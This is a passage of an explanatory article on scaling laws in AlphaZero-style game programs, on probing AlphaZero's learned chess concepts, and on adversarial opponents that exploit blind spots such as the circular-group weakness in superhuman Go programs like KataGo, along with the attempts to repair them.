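The exponent α was 0.55 in both games. A tenfold advantage in compute therefore gives odds of 10^0.55, or about 3.5 to 1, and an expected score of 78 per cent. The same formula holds for network size when every network trains for long enough, with an exponent of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago.

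The best network size should grow as the compute budget raised to a power, which is the compute exponent divided by the size exponent. In Connect Four that power is about 0.62, so with ten times as much compute, the best network should be about four times as large. This prediction matched the best sizes Neumann and Gros had observed.

| Game | Rating gain from ten times the compute | Expected score with twice the compute | Growth in best network size for ten times the compute |
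|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 510 | 71% | Not measured |
| Connect Four | 220 | 59% | 4.2 times |
| Pentago | 220 | 59% | 4.3 times |
| Oware (provisional) | 150 | 56% | 3.1 times |

The two games had almost the same exponents despite very different numbers of moves, but the exponent for Hex was more than twice as large. Neumann and Gros could not explain the gap, and suggested that it might come from the type of game or from the networks. Jones had made his networks deeper as well as wider, while Neumann and Gros kept the depth of theirs fixed.

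Jones had summarised his result as a player with twice the compute winning two games in three, although his formula gives 71 per cent. Two in three matches a toy model that he had learned of from Christiano. In the model, each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the highest number wins. Jones found the resemblance striking but treated it as a coincidence until someone had tested other games. The Connect Four and Pentago results, at 59 per cent, don't fit the model.

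A forecaster could not have used these slopes to predict progress in Go. KataGo's run of 2019–2020 used about 13 times as much compute as its run of June 2019 and gained about 1,000 points, or roughly 900 per tenfold increase. Part of that gain came from more efficient training, but the slope is still steeper than in any of the small games. The useful forecasts came from small runs of the same game. Brundage's extrapolation before the Lee Sedol match was one of these, though it was based on varying the hardware used during play and on far fewer data points.

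Neumann and Gros also compared their rule for network size with DeepMind's programs. If it applies to Go, chess and shogi, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had networks up to a hundred times too small for their training budgets. DeepMind's published training curves also suggest the networks were too small, because they end in long, nearly flat stretches, while the most efficient runs in Connect Four and Pentago stopped well before the network had finished improving. But Connect Four and Pentago are much smaller games than Go, and the researchers used a simpler type of network. Larger networks also leave less time for search. In Connect Four, when Neumann and Gros gave every network the same computing budget per move, the largest ones fell below the trend.

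### Where larger networks played worse

The scaling laws for Connect Four and Pentago stop near perfect play, which no network can surpass. In Oware, an African game in which players move seeds between pits and capture them, the law stopped much earlier. Small and medium-sized networks followed it, but the largest were weaker than some smaller ones. In 2022 Neumann and Gros suspected that the cause was how the program encoded the board, using whole numbers where other games use zeros and ones.

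In a later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found the same reversal in checkers and proposed another cause. They counted how often each position came up in the programs' games. In Connect Four and Pentago, the counts roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the tenth most common item appears about a tenth as often as the most common. Random play gives a similar pattern, so it comes mainly from how the games branch and not from good strategy.

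The networks judged common positions more accurately than rare ones. This is odd because the most common positions come early in the game, when a conventional search takes longest to work out who is winning.

Oware and checkers games end with few pieces left, so many games pass through the same late positions. Outside roughly the hundred most common positions in Oware, more than 80 per cent come from late in the game. Larger networks evaluated these late positions better and the openings worse. The largest network first learned to evaluate the openings, then got somewhat worse at them while still improving on late positions.

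Neumann and Gros suggest that the program retains what it learns about late positions because their results are already decided, whereas the value of an opening position changes as the program improves. Knowledge of late positions helps little, since even a short search can find the right move there. However, removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem, so the explanation is incomplete.

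The results of the smaller Oware networks showed no sign of the reversal, so a forecaster who fitted a line to them would have predicted further gains. Go and chess games don't usually shrink to a small set of endings, so this explanation gives no reason to expect the same failure there.

### Probing AlphaZero for chess concepts

The scaling studies measure a network only by its rating. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined what the network had learned at each stage of training. The team, from DeepMind and Google, included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion. They trained AlphaZero on chess for a million steps and saved a copy of the network every thousand steps.

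The researchers defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. A simple example equals 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took others from Stockfish 8, such as its scores for mobility, king safety and threats, and wrote 116 of their own.

When the network evaluates a position, each of its 20 main layers produces 16,384 numbers, **z**. The team trained a linear probe, a weighted sum **w**·**z** + *b*, to predict the value of one concept from the numbers in one layer. The training also penalised large weights, which forced most of them to zero, so the probe could use only a small part of the layer. They measured its accuracy on new positions by

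r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average).

An r² of 0.75 means the probe's squared errors are a quarter as large as those from guessing the average. Every probe used positions from the same collection of human games, so a change in accuracy between two copies of the network reflects a change in the network. The researchers also trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers, to check that the accuracy came from the network's own calculations.

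Many concepts became easier to predict from about step 32,000. Others fit the same period:

| Training steps | Change in the network |
|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | Learns most of what it will know about the value of pieces |
| 25,000–60,000 | Adopts standard opening moves |
| 32,000 onwards | Mobility, king safety and threats start to affect its evaluations |
| 64,000 | Probes predict Stockfish 8's total score with an r² above 0.75 |
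| 128,000 | The same probes level off, and piece values approach those that chess players use |

Kramnik reached similar conclusions by looking at 100 games between each pair of copies of the network before he saw the other results. The copy from step 16,000 lost because it misjudged the value of pieces in complex positions, while the copy from step 32,000 judged piece values well. By step 64,000 the main improvement was in king safety, and by step 128,000 the program was much better at judging which attacks would succeed.

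Probes show that a layer contains information related to a concept, but not that the network uses it. Low accuracy can also mislead. Accuracy for threats and the difference in material peaks in an early layer and drops sharply in later ones, probably because the network has already used the information and discarded it, or has stored it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

Probes could predict fairly well whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network was already computing at least one move ahead without any search. This helps to explain Jones's trade between training and search, because more training may reduce the need for search partly by moving some of this lookahead into the network.

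### How the openings changed

At first AlphaZero's network gave all 20 possible opening moves about the same probability, and little changed for 25,000 training steps. Over about the next 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent of the run, it adopted 1.e4, the advance of the king's pawn by two squares. The combined probability of the four most common human replies to that move rose from 20 per cent at the start to 80 per cent by step 60,000. Some moves gained probability only briefly. One was advancing the queen's pawn after both sides had advanced their king's pawns, which the network dropped in favour of developing a knight.

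McGrath and colleagues compared this with recorded human games. Almost every recorded game between 1400 and 1800 began with 1.e4, and players added alternatives over the centuries. AlphaZero started with every option and narrowed them down. The researchers measured the variety of first moves in bits, with an even choice among 20 moves equal to 4.32. Variety in human games rose from 0.33 bits to 1.87 by the end of the twentieth century, while AlphaZero's fell to between 2.76 and 3.02 in three runs. Human history would therefore have been a poor guide to how AlphaZero's openings would develop.

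Repeated runs also differed in their details. In the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White brings out a bishop on the third move, Black can attack the bishop with a pawn or play the Berlin defence, a knight move that Kramnik made popular at the top level. Two of four runs gave the pawn move more than 85 per cent of the probability, and the other two gave the Berlin defence more than 88 per cent. Experts consider the two replies about equally good.

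### Corner sequences in Go

Go players study joseki, standard sequences of moves in the corners. Silver and colleagues recorded when AlphaGo Zero discovered the joseki that people use and which ones it preferred at different times in its three-day training run. In the first hours, it favored a weak corner move. By hour 47, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, in which a player places a stone deep inside a corner that the opponent has begun to claim. Professionals also play this sequence often, but AlphaGo Zero later replaced it with a previously unknown variation.

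By hour 47 the program had already overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol. So when it took up a standard human sequence and then dropped it, it was playing at a level where people could no longer use human practice to predict what came next.

A timeline of the program's favourite sequence can make a gradual change look sudden. If one sequence appears in 26 per cent of corners and another in 25 per cent, a shift of two points can replace the favourite while the games stay almost the same. The timeline is good evidence of which sequences the program tried, but weaker evidence of how abruptly its play changed.

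### Smooth ratings and sudden skills

Jones found no jumps in strength, and DeepMind's published rating curves for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero also look smooth. McGrath's team found a short period in which many concepts and openings appeared. Both findings can be true. If a program's strength came from 100 skills worth 30 rating points each, and each skill appeared suddenly, the total would still climb in steps too small to see on a chart covering 3,000 points. The steps would be visible only if many skills appeared together.

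In chess, many concepts did appear close together, while the rating was rising quickly. McGrath's team played copies of the network against each other from two sets of openings, one tactical and one quieter. The program gained 343 to 365 points between steps 32,000 and 64,000, but only 123 to 152 over the next doubling, to step 128,000. The rating had no visible jump, but of the periods they measured, it rose fastest while the concepts were appearing.

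The change in openings looks less sudden when it is measured on the Elo scale, like playing strength. The four replies to 1.e4 rose from 20 to 80 per cent, which moved the odds from 1:4 to 4:1. That is a factor of 16, or about 480 Elo points (400 · log₁₀ 16). The rise took place between steps 25,000 and 60,000, about one and a quarter doublings of training, so the rate was roughly 380 points per doubling. The program's playing strength was growing at nearly the same rate. A percentage that moves from low to high always looks like a sudden switch in the middle, even when the odds change steadily.

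The 25,000 steps before that are harder to explain in this way. During those steps the network was learning what the pieces were worth, but its opening probabilities hardly changed. McGrath's team suggests that a good opening brings no advantage until a program knows enough about material to exploit it. If so, the delay was real, because the network had to learn one skill before the other.

The choice of test also affects how much of the progress from scaling is visible. In 2022 Neumann and Gros tested how well their Connect Four networks predicted the winner in positions from random games, checking the predictions against a solver. Larger networks played much better, but their errors on this test barely changed, and rose again at the largest sizes. When the 2024 study sorted positions by how often each arises in play, the larger networks were clearly more accurate.

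### Whether the order was predictable

AlphaZero learned the value of pieces before king safety, as a chess teacher could have guessed from how beginners learn. The same guess would have been wrong in Go, where programs learned ladders late although people learn them early. Kramnik thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term planning. Its gains were slightly larger in tactical openings than in quieter ones, by 20 to 30 rating points, but McGrath's team called this circumstantial evidence. The quieter openings also produced more draws, which shrink rating gaps.

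Neumann and Gros found that networks judge common positions best, but this doesn't show that the order in which skills appear can be predicted from the rules alone. They mostly compared networks at the end of training, so they measured what each network knew and not when it had learned it. The starting position of chess occurs in every game, yet AlphaZero's choice of first move stayed close to random for 25,000 training steps.

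The timing of the concepts' appearance was even harder to predict than their order. AlphaZero updated the network that played its training games every 1,000 steps, and McGrath's team notes that a different interval would have changed when the rapid period began. As with the ratings, the best way to predict a run was to look at a finished one, because the concepts developed in a very similar way when the team trained AlphaZero again.

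Probes also find only the concepts that someone thought to test. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used AlphaZero's training history to pick out complex positions, and extracted from the network chess concepts that humans had not defined. They worked with four leading grandmasters to check that people could understand and apply the concepts. Nobody could have forecast when AlphaZero would learn these concepts, because chess players had not yet named them.

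## Weaknesses found in Go programs stronger than any human

McGrath's team studied what AlphaZero had learned by playing itself, and other researchers have looked for what programs trained this way fail to learn. Silver had argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that more self-play corrects a program's errors, which suggested such failures would be few. He also predicted that as computing power grows, new versions would beat earlier ones 100–0.

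The prediction about scores looks correct so far. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, gained about 1,000 Elo points in the larger training run after June 2019, though extra computing was not the only cause. A program with that lead over its opponent wins 99.7 per cent of games and has a 73 per cent chance of winning 100 in a row.

A match between two versions of a program can't expose errors that both make. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find such errors in KataGo. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was far stronger than any human, and it had learned by playing an opponent that was always trying to beat it.

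### An opponent trained against a frozen KataGo

The team trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed KataGo network. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. The team could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights directly.

The team trained the adversary with a modified version of AlphaZero's method. It played against KataGo instead of itself, and it trained only on its own moves so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search took the opponent's replies from KataGo's network. An adversary that loses every game learns little, so the team started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one each time the adversary won more than half of its games. Later they also increased KataGo's visits, the number of simulations it runs for each move.

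The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional. Its training took 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. It won because KataGo passed too early. Under the rules used, the game ends when both sides pass, and stones that people would agree to remove as dead stay on the board and stop the territory around them from counting. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and each time it had estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent.

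Some people suspected that KataGo was only following human custom. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off the features that make it do so, and that the rules they used were among the most common in its training. The flaw was real, but the adversary could not exploit it when KataGo used 32 or more search visits per move. The adversary also lost every game once the team forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. The ban caused a new error, because in some corner positions whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. The team later trained another adversary that won by setting up such positions.

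### Circular groups

The team then trained an adversary against KataGo with the ban in place. It found a weakness that much deeper search did not remove, and it won just as reliably when the team lifted the ban:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo passes the best human players at about 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Search clearly helped KataGo, but the fall in its loss rate from 82 to 72 per cent could be due to chance, since there were only 50 games at each setting.

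The adversary was a poor Go player. The team let the public play it online for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. A novice on the team also beat it. Yet the Elo formula would put the adversary more than 1,200 points above the best human, because a program that wins 97.3 per cent of games is rated about 620 points above its opponent. The formula fails here because it assumes that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat weaker ones. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that this assumption holds better in games like Go as players become stronger.

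In one game against KataGo at 1,600 visits, KataGo put its chance of winning above 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a small group in one corner that looked dead, and KataGo surrounded it with a chain of stones that closed into a ring. From move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it did not and lost the whole ring. In such games KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99 per cent confidence until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

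David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that the error may come from the network counting a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information would return to where it started and the network would count the same liberties again, making the group look safe. The team found that changing a stone or two to break a ring, without affecting which groups were safe or what the best move was, greatly changed the evaluations of many KataGo networks. The difference was concentrated in a few parts of one late layer. These findings fit Wu's explanation and tie the error to the ring shape, but do not establish that double counting causes it.

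More search corrected some of these errors. In ten positions where KataGo had made the losing mistake at 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight with 500,000 visits. Those positions came from an early adversary, which had trained against KataGo using at most 256 visits. The final adversary had trained against up to 131,072 visits, and its traps took longer to close, about 8.4 moves on average instead of 6.4. In five positions from the final adversary's wins against KataGo at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion.

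### Other programs and a human player

The same adversary, with no further training, won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than those of its new opponents.

AlphaZero had exploitable weaknesses too. Timbers and colleagues, including two of AlphaZero's developers, trained a similar adversary against a copy of it. That adversary won 90 per cent of games when the copy did not search and 65 per cent when the copy used 800 visits, according to Wang and colleagues, who could not tell whether the copy was superhuman at 800 visits. Their estimates of its strength range from the level of a top-300 human player to slightly above the best.

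Kellin Pelrine, an expert Go player on Wang's team, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the ring attack without a computer's help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by other people. He then gave that program three, five and nine handicap stones, and won every time. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, SAI and FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent.

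### Attempts at repair

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. He had picked the positions by hand, which took several hours. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. Wang's team then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Attacks did need more computing after the repair. The team had needed about 1,200 days of computing on one graphics card to win 94 per cent of games against the unrepaired KataGo at that setting, and guessed that reaching 90 per cent against the repaired one would take about 10,000 days.

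As Wu kept adding positions, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reported new attacks. One adversary won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits by inducing a larger, longer ring. Another exploited an unrelated flaw in the December 2023 network. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones and then could not take one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but won less often against deeper search.

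Wu had used few ring positions to avoid weakening KataGo's normal play, but Tseng's team put robustness first. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo on a mix of 18 per cent games against the latest adversary and 82 per cent self-play, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. Each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it had trained with. The ninth adversary still won 42 per cent of its games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits.

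They also trained a separate adversary that had never played the earlier versions, using less than 5 per cent of the computing used for the final KataGo. It won 81 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds gave some protection when KataGo searched deeply.

A third repair changed the type of network. Wu had suspected that KataGo's convolutional layers led it to learn a local rule for judging groups, which broke down on large ones. Tseng's team used self-play alone to train a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They judged it about as strong as the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original ring adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, an adversary won 78 per cent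 at 65,536 visits.

| Repair | Program's visits per move | Best new ring adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, with more positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates can't be used to rank the repairs, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. But convolution is unlikely to be the cause of the weakness, because a transformer trained from scratch on its own games developed it too. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play is the cause, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

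### Why self-play leaves gaps

In Silver's account, the program can correct an error only after it loses a game it had rated as a likely win. In self-play, both sides use the same network. If that network wrongly judges a ring to be safe, neither side has a reason to defend or attack it, so the ring is not captured and no result contradicts the judgement. AlphaGo's delusions may have survived in the same way.

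Random exploration does not fill the gap. The noise in AlphaZero's training makes it try unusual single moves, but the adversary in the game above needed more than a hundred moves to surround the ring. A single move towards that plan gains nothing, so the search drops it.

Rare positions also have little weight in training. KataGo had played about 57 million games by the time Wang's team attacked it. If a ring in danger had decided one game in 100,000, KataGo would have seen about 570 such games, too few to affect its average error much. Wu's 0.08 per cent would have made such games 80 times as common. The true frequency is unknown, but these rings are very uncommon in normal play.

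The positions in the games that exposed the passing flaw were not too hard for a neural network to judge. Just before the end of those games, KataGo's forecast of the final score was wrong by about 220 points. The adversary's forecast was wrong by only about 2, although the adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers and KataGo's had 40. The adversary had played many games of this kind, while KataGo had probably seen almost none.

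Missing experience can't be the whole explanation, because KataGo met a great many rings over nine rounds and still lost to rings of a slightly different shape. People who understand the idea find the variants about equally easy to defend against. The network seems to have learned to handle particular shapes without learning the general rule.

Self-play can also miss moves in openings that people study. The Flying Dagger, a family of corner sequences, requires unusual moves to avoid a disadvantage. Wu had to add a large collection of its variations to KataGo's training by hand.

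Some forms of self-play provably approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but they train against a mixture of all past strategies rather than mainly the latest one. Both teams suggest training against a varied population of players, as DeepMind did for its StarCraft program AlphaStar, but neither tried this in Go.

### How far the losses count against the forecasts

The ring attack does not make the forecasts about Go programs wrong, because they concerned matches against people who try to win by playing well. Although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these flaws before. Finding the ring attack took an adversary a million games and 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's own training. The adversary was also specialised to the version it trained against. After the extra training against the repaired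 KataGo, its win rate against the old one fell from 97 to 56 per cent.

These weaknesses don't contradict Silver's 100–0 prediction either, because it was about games between successive versions. But they weaken his argument that self-play finds and corrects errors. KataGo had used far more computing than its June 2019 version, which was already superhuman, and it still misjudged positions that a beginner could handle.

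The need for a tailored opponent also protects the programs less than it might seem, because the tailoring has to happen only once. Pelrine used the attack without a computer, and it worked against programs whose networks nobody had studied to develop it. Experts have since carried out several of the attacks on the repaired programs by hand, including the one on the transformer. A forecast that programs would beat the best humans was right for players who did not know about the rings, but by 2023 an expert who did know could beat a superhuman program after giving it a nine-stone handicap.
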